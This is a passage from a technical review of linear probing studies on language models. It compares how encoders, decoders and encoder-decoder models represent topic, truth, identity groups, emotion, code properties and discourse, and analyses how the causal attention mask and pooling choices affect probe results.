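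The spread of the tweets doesn't show whether the models differ either. In the permutation test, gpt-oss-20b's result was below the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.025) and BERT's was not (p = 0.130), but this doesn't establish a difference between the models, and BERT had the larger F̃. Adding an instruction to classify the tweet did not raise F̃ in either model.

### Scientific topics in eleven decoders

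Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, studied topic with far more text. They collected between 14,560 and 20,000 scientific paper abstracts from each of computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics. They ran the abstracts through 11 decoders and took the last token's hidden state at every layer.

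For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they fitted a support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximizes the margin between two classes. They set it to allow practically no errors and counted a pair as separable if the classifier labeled every abstract correctly. The table gives the results at each model's best layer.

| Model | Dimensions | Average accuracy | Separable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
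| GPT-2 (124M) | 768 | 96.68% | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 1,024 | 97.53% | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 1,280 | 98.17% | 5 of 15 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 1,600 | 98.70% | 8 of 15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 99.70% | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 99.77% | 14 of 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 99.84% | 14 of 15 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 4,096 | 99.85% | 14 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 99.77% | 14 of 15 |
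| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 100% | 15 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 3 (24B) | 5,120 | 100% | 15 of 15 |

Memorisation alone can't explain the perfect scores. Even the smallest pair has over 31,000 abstracts, about three times the limit Cover's theorem sets for separating random labels in the widest model. Saglam and colleagues left out economics and quantitative finance because each had fewer than 4,000 abstracts, which would have made separation trivial in some models.

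The improvement with model size is harder to interpret, because the number of separable pairs follows width almost exactly. GPT-J, from 2021, separates as many pairs as Mistral 7B, a model of the same width from 2023. Saglam and colleagues suggest that larger spaces capture complex meanings better. But a wider vector also gives the classifier more freedom to fit exceptions, and they test only whether a hyperplane fits the abstracts they collected. With random labels on 37,000 abstracts, about the average for a pair, a least-squares classifier would still get about 66% of them right in 5,120 dimensions and 56% in 768, assuming evenly spread vectors. Testing on unseen abstracts, with all models reduced to the same number of dimensions, would show how much of the trend remains.

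Accuracy rose towards the end of the network, and every model's best layer was among its last three. In contrast, the scores of the grammar probes on GPT-2 XL declined slightly after the first third of the layers. Saglam and colleagues point out that the final hidden state has to support a linear prediction of the next word. The difference makes sense because the field of a text helps with that prediction at almost every position, while the grammatical category of the current word soon becomes less useful. The advantage of late layers may not extend to other properties of sentences. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) cites results on 32 tasks for text vectors in which intermediate layers often beat the last one.

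Saglam and colleagues also tested whether the separation depends on technical terms. They masked words whose general frequency in English fell below a threshold, and raised the threshold in steps. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at a threshold of 10%, but accuracy for the other pairs stayed high up to 50 or 60%. They conclude that information about the field is spread over implicit cues such as sentence structure.

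This conclusion seems premature at low thresholds. In the paper's example of a computer science abstract, the 10% threshold removes only the word "Markovity" and leaves "reinforcement learning" and "replay buffer". At 50%, a reader can no longer identify the field, so high accuracy at that threshold is more interesting. However, the number of masked words may differ between fields. A classifier that receives only the number and positions of the masks would test whether these reveal the field.

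### What an encoder control would add

All 11 models are decoders, so the study can't show whether left-to-right reading or next-word prediction contributes to the separation. Two of them, GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium, have the same depth and width as BERT-base and BERT-large, respectively. Running the same test on both BERT models would therefore be fairly informative and take little compute.

If BERT-large also scored around 97.5%, topic separation at this size would not depend on the decoder design. A clear gap would be harder to explain, because the models learned from different texts and the last token has a different role in each. Testing both models with the average over tokens as well as the last token would show whether the choice of vector causes the gap.

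Counting words may be enough to identify the field of an abstract. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) controls for word counts in its study of moral content by requiring the probe on hidden states to beat a classifier trained on TF-IDF vectors by at least 10 percentage points. These vectors are word counts that give more weight to words that few other texts contain. On scientific abstracts, the TF-IDF classifier might already exceed 90% accuracy, in which case no model could pass. Comparing error rates would work better there, because a fall from 5% to 1% is a large improvement even though accuracy rises by only four points.

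### Truth across architectures

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for representations of truth in the encoders RoBERTa and DeBERTa, the decoder GPT-J, and the encoder-decoders T5, UnifiedQA and T0. Their method, contrast-consistent search, does not require labels showing which statements are true.

The method turns each question into two statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". It normalises the hidden states of the "Yes" statements and the "No" statements separately, which removes the average difference between the two words. It then trains a linear classifier that gives each hidden state h a probability p(h) of being true, by minimising the average of

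[p(h⁺) − (1 − p(h⁻))]² + min(p(h⁺), p(h⁻))²

where h⁺ and h⁻ come from the two answers to the same question. The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises indecision. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 cost 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 cost only 0.01.

This work is historically important because it didn't treat truth directions as unique to decoders. It isn't a clean comparison of architectures, because the models also differed in size and training. Many different directions also satisfy the method's loss about equally well, and the method performed poorly on GPT models. A low score for a decoder could therefore mean that the method chose the wrong direction, even if a probe trained on labelled statements would succeed.

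Research on truth has since concentrated on decoders. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) focuses on models that generate text left to right. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reads the final token, the usual choice for decoders. An encoder can be read at many more positions, but a comparison of truth directions should probably still use the final token.

As a control, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) used pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." and took the hidden state at the full stop, which is the same token in both sentences. Without the full stop, the last tokens would be "star" and "planet", and a classifier could use the words themselves. In that case, a single direction reached an average AUROC of 0.534 across six decoders on the input vectors, before the model had computed anything, when it should have been 0.500.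 Averaging over all tokens has the same problem, because the average includes the word that differs. Using the full stop avoids this problem in encoders as well.

The results also depend on which facts the model has learned. In the decoder Qwen2.5-1.5B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.989 on 45 pairs of common facts, but only 0.854 on 250 pairs from CounterFact, a dataset with many obscure facts. The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact statements. A large decoder might beat a small encoder on such a dataset only because it has learned more facts. Restricting the test to statements that both models complete correctly would make the comparison fairer.

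A single truth direction may not work for both affirmative and negated statements. Vicidomini found that a direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The second score is far below chance, so the direction systematically ranked false negated statements above true ones.

A linear classifier can still handle both affirmative and negated statements, unless their truth directions are exact opposites, as in the exclusive-or example with film reviews. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the two directions had a cosine of −0.415, an angle of about 115 degrees. A direction halfway between them is 57 degrees from each and retains about 54% of each one's length. It reached an AUROC of 0.954 on the negated statements. A comparison between encoders and decoders should therefore train probes on both kinds of statement, because a probe trained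 only on affirmative ones would partly measure how each model represents negation.

### How a truth direction can arise

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that a model trained to predict words represents truth because false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so recognising one helps the model predict the next. In a collection of news articles with factuality labels, about 2.1% of the events mentioned were definitely false. If these had been scattered independently, both events would be false in about 0.044% of pairs. Among pairs from the same article, the figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

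They built a small artificial language to study the effect. Each text has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". In most texts both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that detects an error in the first pair should therefore be less confident about the second.

The paper's simplest model is a one-layer transformer. At the first attribute, it compares the predicted attribute with the actual one. If "Paris" follows "France", the contributions of the two attributes cancel and leave a short vector, but if "Rome" follows, they don't cancel and the vector is longer. A linear probe cannot detect this difference in length, because the vectors for false statements lie in many directions around those for true ones.

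Normalisation, which divides a hidden state by its length, makes the difference linear. Suppose every hidden state also has a component of size 1, perpendicular to the remainder from the comparison. If the remainder has length 0 for true statements and 2 for false ones, the total lengths are 1 and √5. After normalisation, the common component is 1 for true statements and about 0.45 for false ones, so a threshold of 0.7 separates them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that their one-layer model has a linear separator for truth at this position with normalisation, but not without it.

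During training, such models memorised the facts after about 1,000 batches of text, while the truth direction appeared only after about 7,500. Small transformers trained on pairs of CounterFact sentences also learned the facts before the truth direction.

In the decoder Llama 3 8B, a linear classifier separated true from false statements about people's languages with over 95% accuracy in every middle and late layer. Misleading context made the correct answer less likely, as the hypothesis predicts. Its probability was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after true ones. Shifting the hidden states in one layer along the direction from the average of the false statements to the average of the true ones tended to raise this probability again. This suggests that the model uses the direction, but doesn't show that the direction arose as it did in the small model.

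The basic incentive does not depend on reading from left to right, since an encoder could also use a false statement to adjust its guess for a hidden word in a neighbouring sentence. Ravfogel and colleagues trained only decoders, so their experiments do not show whether encoders learn to do this.

### One probe on encoders and decoders: protected groups

Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer (2026), in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models*, ran the same probes on many encoders and decoders to detect which identity groups, such as genders or ethnicities, a text refers to. For each model, they averaged the final-layer hidden states over all tokens and trained a linear classifier with four-fold cross-validation.

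They report PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases detected. Random guessing gets a score of about the share of positive examples, so 0.20 can be far better than chance for a rare group, and scores for different datasets are not comparable. The table shows the linear classifier's results on five datasets, averaged over the models in each family.

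| Family | Design | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Jigsaw | SBIC | ImplicitHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | Encoder | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| BERT | Encoder | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| DeBERTa | Encoder | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| DistilBERT | Encoder | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| RoBERTa | Encoder | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek | Decoder | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
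| Llama | Decoder | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| OPT | Decoder | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Pythia | Decoder | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

The decoder families average between 0.47 and 0.49 across the five datasets, and the encoder families between 0.24 and 0.46. The decoders' lead is consistent, but RoBERTa scores almost as high, and the gap between RoBERTa and DeBERTa is many times larger than the gap between RoBERTa and Llama. The lead could come from size, since the study includes decoders with up to 7 billion parameters, far more than BERT or RoBERTa. Size doesn't explain all the differences, though, because DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, slightly outperforms BERT.

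We can learn little about architecture from two other datasets because nearly every family scored at or close to 1.00 on them. In one, a collection of biographies, the gender labels come from the pronouns in the text, so a probe only has to detect words such as "she". The hate-speech datasets are harder, but the labels used here identify the groups that a text mentions or attacks, so the scores don't measure whether a probe can separate hateful from harmless texts, the question Ponde and colleagues asked.

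Schröder and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the same vectors, but it raised DeBERTa's low scores by at most 0.06 on these datasets, so the concept is probably not clearly present in a nonlinear form. The scores may be low because the averaged final-layer vectors contain little information about the concept, or because training failed to find it.

Problems in training the probes could plausibly explain DeBERTa's scores. To avoid tuning the learning rate for each model, Schröder and colleagues used an optimiser that sets its own step size, and for some models up to 19% of the runs never converged. *Lost in State Space* (2026) found that probes on Mamba, a type of language model that doesn't use attention, were unstable unless the hidden states were normalised first. In one run, a probe gave the same answer for all 1,043 validation sentences, which would still count as 69%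 accuracy because that answer was the more common one. Standardising DeBERTa's vectors and probing its earlier layers would show whether its scores reflect the model or the probing procedure.

Across all models, the linear classifier did very slightly better than the neural network. The clearest exception was Jigsaw, where the network did better. Jigsaw has at least ten times as many examples as the other two hate-speech datasets, so the network may need more data to learn anything the linear classifier can't. When Schröder and colleagues trained on Jigsaw and tested on other datasets, the network kept its advantage on average. Some of the information about groups therefore seems to be nonlinear, but it is hard to detect with small datasets.

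OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models scored 0.80 on CrowS-Pairs, well above every family in the table. OpenAI offers these models for producing vectors of whole texts and hasn't published their architecture. Their lead suggests that training a model to produce good text vectors can matter more than the small difference between the encoders and decoders in the table.

### Emotion and sentiment

Studies of emotion in recent models also mostly use decoders. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) trained logistic regression to choose among six emotions from the last token's hidden state at every layer of five Llama and Gemma models.

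Without any instruction, the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B reached 97% accuracy on texts written by a language model but only 57% on tweets. Adding an instruction to identify the emotion raised accuracy on the tweets to 81%. A 1-billion-parameter Llama improved similarly, from 56% to 82%. Probing only the last token without an instruction could therefore understate what a decoder can represent.

*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) probes sentiment and emotion, again in Llama models, with both linear and nonlinear classifiers. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) also includes encoders, comparing probes on a frozen Llama 3.2 3B with separate DeBERTa and RoBERTa classifiers. The strongest probe was competitive on two sets of film reviews and did best on a set of emotion-labelled texts.

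This is useful to someone who already runs Llama and wants to classify text with little extra compute, but it doesn't compare linear separability. The strongest probe learns attention weights over tokens and layers, so it isn't linear, while the encoders are complete classifiers built for the task. A fair comparison would require freezing the encoders too and training the same linear probe on every model.

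## The two halves of encoder-decoder models

The encoder and decoder in an encoder-decoder model are trained together on the same text, usually with vectors of the same width. Comparing them therefore avoids several of the problems with comparing BERT to Llama. In the studies so far, encoder vectors usually did better on properties of single words. The differences were smaller for whole sentences and depended heavily on how the vectors were pooled. Most of this evidence comes from models released between 2019 and 2021.

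### From the input to the output word

Suppose a model reads a description of several beakers of coloured liquid, then reads that someone empties the second one, and has to write the next instruction. The encoder computes a vector for every input token at every layer. Any of these vectors, including those at the words that first described the second beaker, can reflect that it is now empty.

The decoder receives this information only through cross-attention. At output position t, one attention head computes

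cₜ = Σⱼ aₜⱼVhⱼ

where hⱼ is the encoder's final vector for input token j, V is a learned matrix and the weights aₜⱼ add up to 1. If "empty" adds a vector v to the encoder's output at one token, and that token has a weight of 0.3, then cₜ shifts by 0.3Vv, as long as the weights themselves don't change. A concept that is linear in the encoder therefore stays linear in this step unless V removes it, but a small weight can make it faint.

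The decoder adds the result to its own hidden state, which its later layers process further. As in other decoders, the last hidden state has to support a linear prediction of the next word, but the encoder's output does not have to.

A researcher can probe the encoder's vector at any input token, the cross-attention output cₜ, or the decoder's hidden state at any output position. A successful probe on the encoder does not show that the concept reaches the decoder. In encoder-decoder models with 4 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues found that output tokens concentrated their cross-attention on nearly the same subset of input tokens. If a concept can be read only from the vectors of other input tokens, little information about it may reach the decoder.

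Comparing the halves also doesn't isolate the effect of the attention mask, because the decoder has to predict the next token, while the encoder usually learns only what helps the decoder do so. The text given to the decoder affects the result too. If both halves receive the same text, self-attention at each decoder position covers only the earlier part of the decoder's input, but cross-attention gives that position indirect access to the whole text.

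### Entity states in BART and T5

The beaker example comes from Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*. They trained BART and T5 further on such instructions, then froze the encoder and fitted a linear probe to predict each beaker's final contents from the average of the encoder's output vectors for the words that first described that beaker.

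The probe was right for 75.0% of beakers in BART and 75.5% in T5. This was a modest improvement over an untrained network, which gave 64.9%, and over assuming that nothing had changed since the description, which gave 62.7%. The improvement was larger in a text adventure game, where the probe had to recover the properties and relations of all the objects at once. It succeeded 48.7% of the time with BART and 53.8% with T5, compared with 11.3% with an untrained network.

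The beaker probe depends on the encoder's bidirectional attention mask, because a decoder's vectors at a beaker's first description could not reflect later sentences.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the decoder uses this information. They wrote pairs of texts with the same starting state, where the first beaker is emptied in one text and the second beaker in the other. In the encoder's output for the first text, they replaced the vectors describing the second beaker with those from the other text, so that the output would represent both beakers as empty. The share of generated instructions that made sense with both beakers empty rose from 20.4% to 57.7% in BART and from 37.9% to 75.4% in T5.

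This experiment follows a concept from the encoder to the output words, which a probe cannot do. But it replaced whole vectors, not just the direction the probe found, so the decoder may have relied on other information in those vectors. The study also did not probe the decoder, so it cannot show which half makes the state easier to read.

### Encoder and decoder vectors for source code

In *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, Troshin and Chirkova (2022) compared the encoder and decoder halves of PLBART and CodeT5, which are versions of BART and T5 for program code. They fitted linear probes to every layer for eight tasks. The table gives error rates for the best layer of each half on four of those tasks.

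| Task | PLBART encoder | PLBART decoder | CodeT5 encoder | CodeT5 decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the wrong variable? | 8.0% | 11.2% | 4.6% | 17.6% |
| Is the variable declared here? | 4.2% | 4.9% | 1.4% | 6.1% |
| Does data flow between two tokens? | 16.7% | 19.1% | 16.1% | 23.0% |
| Is the code readable? | 22.6% | 23.7% | 24.7% | 24.6% |

The decoder did about as well as the encoder or worse on almost every task. The clearest exception was predicting the depth of a program's syntax tree, where PLBART's decoder was off by 0.820 levels on average and its encoder by 0.866. The readability result is not very informative, because that dataset has only 200 examples.

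Troshin and Chirkova suggest that the encoder does better because its purpose is to give the decoder rich representations. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the gap is much larger in CodeT5 than in PLBART.

Another possible explanation is that each decoder position has access only to the decoder's input up to that point. A wrong variable may look correct until later lines show what the programmer meant. Troshin and Chirkova give this reason for the weak result of CodeGPT2, a decoder, on the same task. But they do not report what text they gave to the decoder halves of PLBART and CodeT5. If the encoder received the whole program, cross-attention would have given the decoder some access to the later lines.

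The declaration task helps test the prefix explanation. The researchers inserted a statement that prints a variable, and the probe had to classify whether the variable was in scope there. The answer depends only on earlier code, so a prefix contains everything the decoder needs. CodeT5's decoder still made over four times as many errors as its encoder. Missing context therefore can't explain the gap on this task, though it may contribute to the gap on wrong variables.

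CodeT5's training probably explains more of the large gaps between its halves. Its developers trained the encoder's output directly to mark which tokens are identifiers, such as the names of variables and functions. PLBART's training had no such task, and its halves scored nearly the same on declarations. If this is the reason, CodeT5's gaps mostly reflect the extra training task.

### Discourse, layer by layer

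In *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021) tested how well models represent discourse, the way clauses and sentences fit together. They probed versions of BART and T5 that have six encoder layers followed by six decoder layers. Their probes were small neural networks, so the scores are better evidence of what information the vectors contain than of whether that information is linearly separable. The table compares the best encoder layer with the best decoder layer.

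| Task | BART encoder | BART decoder | T5 encoder | T5 decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the next sentence | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Restore the order of sentences | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Choose a connective, such as "but" | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Tell central from supporting parts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Name the relation between parts | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
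| Find the boundaries of clauses | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Choose the ending of a story | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

The scores are accuracies, except for sentence order (a rank correlation) and clause boundaries (an F1 score). Koto and colleagues conclude that BART was the best model overall, but only in its encoder. They suggest that its decoder is worse at understanding text because it is specialized for generating it.

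The BART results don't support this very well. Its two halves score within 0.03 of each other on six of the seven tasks, and the decoder is better at story endings. Almost all of the encoder's lead comes from clause boundaries. T5's encoder leads more consistently, but the T5 model was the smallest version, with about 60 million parameters.

*How Does Pretraining Improve Discourse-Aware Translation?* (2023) found that discourse probes did best on the ninth of BART's 12 layers, which is in the decoder, although accuracy stayed below 60% at every layer. This agrees with the connective task in the table, where BART's highest score came from layers 8 to 10.

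BART's decoder did badly on only one of the seven tasks, finding clause boundaries, where the score dropped from 0.62 in the last encoder layer to 0.10 in the first decoder layer. The reason may be that only this task labels individual tokens, while for the others the researchers averaged BART's vectors over each sentence.

The causal mask could be partly responsible, since GPT-2 reached only 0.42 on boundaries while RoBERTa reached 0.92. But BERT reached only 0.56 and T5's encoder 0.40, so attending in both directions is not enough for a high score.

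An indexing error could have a similar effect. During training, a decoder's input runs one position behind its target, and a researcher who overlooks this shift will pair each label with the vector of a neighbouring word. Sentence averages would hardly change, but scores for single tokens could drop sharply. Koto and colleagues don't describe the decoder's input, so it is unclear whether their study has this error.

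### One vector per sentence in T5

Ni, Hernández Ábrego and colleagues (2021), in *Sentence-T5*, compared ways of getting a single sentence vector from T5. They fitted logistic regression to frozen vectors for seven classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment or question type. To get the decoder vector, they gave the sentence to the encoder and only a start symbol to the decoder, then used the first vector the decoder produced.

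| Vector | Average accuracy without further training |
|---|---|
| Average over the encoder's output | 88.96% |
| Encoder's output at the first token | 83.38% |
| First decoder output | 81.69% |

Most of the encoder's 7.3-point lead comes from pooling. With a single vector from each half, the lead is 1.7 points, and the decoder is better on four of the seven tasks.

T5's span-filling task may explain the decoder's lower average here. The decoder always begins that task by writing the same marker, so a correct first output requires no information about the sentence. T5's original training also included some ordinary labelled tasks, in which the first output does depend on the input, and this may be why the vector is as informative as it is. Missing context can't explain the lower average, because the decoder's first position can attend to the whole encoded sentence.

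The difference disappeared when Ni and colleagues trained the models further to give related sentences similar vectors. The encoder average then scored 88.66% and the first decoder vector 88.88%. In larger models with the same extra training, the encoder average led by 0.6 to 0.7 points. With this training, a decoder's vector can therefore be almost as useful to a linear classifier as an encoder's.

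The ranking also depends on the measure. Before the extra training, cosine similarities between first-token encoder vectors had a correlation of only 0.10 with human judgments of sentence similarity. The correlation was 0.23 for the first decoder vectors, even though their average classification accuracy was lower.

### Encoder-decoder models from 2025

Apart from the truth probes on T5-type models, there is little probing work on encoder-decoders. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for explaining language models, lists only two probing studies of them, one by Li and colleagues and one by Koto and colleagues. Both date from 2021 and use BART and T5. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out the work on source code.

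The main encoder-decoders of 2025 are RedLLM, which Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch, and T5Gemma, Google's release of the converted Gemma models. The papers that introduced them evaluate the models on tasks, not with linear probes on their hidden states.

*Encoder-Decoder Gemma* reports the test closest to a probe, using SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tasks. The researchers put a classifier on the last token's vector and then trained the whole model. Gemma 2 2B, a decoder, scored 75.5%, while the converted model, with an encoder of the same size, scored 88.1%. The researchers think bidirectional attention is the likely reason for the higher score.

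This result is weaker evidence about the causal mask than it looks. The converted model had been trained on up to 2 trillion additional tokens. All the weights also changed during the test, so the scores reflect how well each model adapts, not just what was linearly readable beforehand. Most importantly, the gap almost vanished when both models had already been tuned on instructions and human feedback (86.2% for the decoder, 87.9% for the encoder-decoder). If the mask were the main obstacle, this tuning should not have helped the decoder so much.

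RedLLM would be better suited to a probing study. Zhang and colleagues trained it at five sizes, from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, and for each size they trained a decoder-only model with the same vector width on the same data. The largest RedLLM has 14 encoder and 14 decoder layers, while the corresponding decoder-only model has 32. The match isn't perfect, because RedLLM learned to predict only the second half of each stretch of text, so it had half as many prediction targets.

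A researcher could give the same labelled texts to RedLLM's encoder, its decoder half and the partner model, and fit linear probes to all three. The decoder half is worth running twice, once with the full text in the encoder and once with only a single token there. The second run nearly removes the contribution of cross-attention. Zhang and colleagues found that an encoder input this short made RedLLM's predictions on short texts much worse, but that the effect was considerably smaller in larger models, so the largest ones would be the best choice. If the decoder half matched the encoder only in the first run, its weakness in the second would come mainly from missing context. If it fell behind in both runs, even on concepts that depend only on earlier words, the cause would more likely be what the decoder learned to predict.

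## How the attention mask limits what each position can encode

A decoder's hidden state at a given position cannot reflect words that come later in the text, so a probe that needs information from those words will fail, whatever the model's size or training. The mask explains much less of the difference between encoders and decoders when the probe uses a vector from the end of the text.

### Two sentences about a bank

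The word "bank" refers to a riverside in "The bank was steep" and probably to a company in "The bank was closed", so a study of word senses would label it differently in each sentence.

Write hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ for the hidden state at position i after layer l. The starting vector hᵢ⁽⁰⁾ depends only on the token at position i and on the position itself. In a decoder, each layer then computes

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = fₗ(h₁⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, …, hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

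where fₗ stands for everything the layer does. The starting vectors for "The", "bank" and "was" are the same in both sentences. If the vectors at these three positions are the same after one layer, they are also the same after the next, because fₗ receives the same inputs. They are therefore the same after every layer, and the two sentences differ only at the fourth word.

A probe's output depends only on the vector it receives, so any probe, linear or nonlinear, gives "bank" the same label in both sentences and gets one of them wrong. In an encoder, fₗ also receives the vector at the fourth word, so the two vectors at "bank" can differ from the first layer on. Whether they differ along a consistent direction for word sense depends on what the encoder has learned.

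The best a probe on a decoder can do is choose the most common label for each prefix (the text up to and including the current token), so its accuracy is at most

E[max_y P(y | prefix)]

where P(y | prefix) is the probability of label y given the prefix and E is the average over texts. If "The bank" refers to a company 80% of the time, the limit for that prefix is 80%. After "We rowed to the bank" it is close to 100%, since the earlier words already settle the sense.

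The limit therefore matters only for concepts that depend on later words, such as the sense of "bank" when the clue comes afterwards, or whether "that" is a determiner or a conjunction. It doesn't affect the number of "dogs" or the tense of "walked", which are visible in the word itself, or the topic of an abstract if the probe uses the last token.

### Probing each word for information about the others

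*Learning to Look at the Other Side* tests this limit with a task from *Spying on your neighbors* (2020), which probes each word of a five-word sentence for properties of the other words. In "The lawyer questioned the judge", for example, a probe on "questioned" might predict whether the object is animate. The table gives the accuracy of logistic regression on final-layer vectors from BERT-large and Sheared-Llama, a 1.3-billion-parameter decoder. The column headings show the example sentence, but the probes used thousands of sentences of this form.

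| Model and concept | The | lawyer | questioned | the | judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared-Llama, animate subject | 54.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 95.9% |
| BERT-large, animate subject | 94.4% | 99.7% | 96.1% | 94.4% | 92.9% |
| Sheared-Llama, animate object | 53.9% | 49.2% | 53.4% | 47.9% | 100% |
| BERT-large, animate object | 92.5% | 81.0% | 87.1% | 92.5% | 98.8% |

The decoder's scores are close to chance before the relevant word and close to perfect from that word on. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* reports the same pattern for two properties of the verb, and for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In ordinary text, a decoder would probably do somewhat better than chance before the object, because after "The lawyer questioned the", the next word is likely to refer to a person. The sentences in this dataset evidently don't allow such guesses.

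BERT-large has identical scores at the first and fourth words for all four properties. Both words are "the", and this version of BERT ignores capitalization, so the code may have used the same vector for both. That would not affect the conclusion about objects, since both words come before the object.

### What the mask implies for pooling

Suppose two texts of n tokens share their first m tokens. In a decoder, the vectors at the shared positions are identical, so the difference between the two texts' average vectors is (n − m)/n times the difference between their averages over the remaining tokens. For the two bank sentences, averaging shrinks the difference at the last word to a quarter of its size.

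A linear probe can compensate for this with larger weights, but cosine similarity cannot. Suppose two 20-token texts share 15 tokens, and the average vectors of the shared part and of each text's remaining part all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The cosine between the two text vectors is then (3/4)² / ((3/4)² + (1/4)²) = 0.9, although the remaining parts have nothing in common. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* with "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings", which look too similar when a decoder's token vectors are averaged.

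The last token's vector doesn't necessarily summarise the text, even though the last token can draw on all of it. Springer and colleagues compared averaging the vectors of all tokens with using only the last one, on part of MTEB, a benchmark for text vectors that includes classification, search and similarity tasks. With the decoder Mistral 7B and no further training, the average scored 45.9 and the last token 32.5. In a separate test on similar sentences, adding one random token to the end of each text made last-token vectors much less accurate. This fits the explanation in *LLM-based Embeddings* that training shapes the last vector to predict the next token.

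A different prompt can largely solve this, even with the causal mask still in place. When Mistral was prompted to summarise the text in one word, the last token's vector scored 55.0.

If early positions lack context, giving later positions more weight in the average should help a decoder but not a model with bidirectional attention. *LLM2Vec* (BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues, 2024) reports this pattern in three decoders converted to bidirectional attention. On 15 MTEB tasks, switching from a plain to a weighted average raised Llama 2 7B's score from 45.8 to 47.9 before conversion and lowered it from 48.0 to 44.3 afterward.

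Training a model further to produce text vectors makes its last token much more useful. *Making Text Embedders Few-Shot Learners* (2024) found that after such training, most combinations of mask and pooling gave similar results when the prompt contained no worked examples. The exception was a causal mask with averaging. A study that averages over all tokens therefore puts decoders at a disadvantage, which makes their small lead on references to protected groups more impressive.

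### A question before or after the text

For the same reason, an instruction can change a decoder's vectors for a text only if it comes before the text. If a researcher puts "Is this text about physics?" before an abstract, every token of the abstract can attend to the question, so the abstract's vectors change. If the question comes after the abstract, the abstract's tokens can't attend to it, so their vectors and any average over them are exactly the same as without the question. The last token of the whole prompt can still attend to both the abstract and the question. In an encoder, the question can change the abstract's vectors whether it comes before or after the abstract.

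The position of a passage in the prompt can greatly affect a decoder's answers. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 decoders multiple-choice questions about short passages. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came before the question and answer options, and 54.5% when it came last, which was about the same as without any passage. The difference was 2.3 points for the encoder-decoder Flan-T5 and 0.02 points for encoders. A model that mostly guesses also shows no difference, so the encoder result is informative only if the encoders scored well above the 25% expected from guessing.

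When the passage comes after the options, the causal mask prevents the options' vectors from reflecting it. Ok and Lee conclude that this causes the decoders' failure. But the passage's vectors can still reflect the options, and the last token can draw on both, so the decoders' failure to compare the two this way probably depends on what they learned.

Their experiments suggest that the mask explains part of the gap in accuracy. When they replaced the options' vectors with those from the prompt where the passage came first, accuracy rose by 6.0 points, less than half of the gap. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points.

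### Feeding the text twice

Repeating the whole text gives a decoder bidirectional context without changing its mask or weights. In "The bank was steep. The bank was steep.", the second "bank" comes after the first "steep", so its vector can reflect the riverside sense. Springer and colleagues use prompts of the form "Rewrite the sentence: x, rewritten sentence: x" and average only the vectors from the second copy.

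One test of this method compared sentences with the same beginning, using vectors averaged over only that beginning in the second copy. These averaged vectors were usually more similar for two sentences with the same meaning than for two with different meanings. In the first copy, the vectors of the shared beginning are identical, so they could not have shown any difference.

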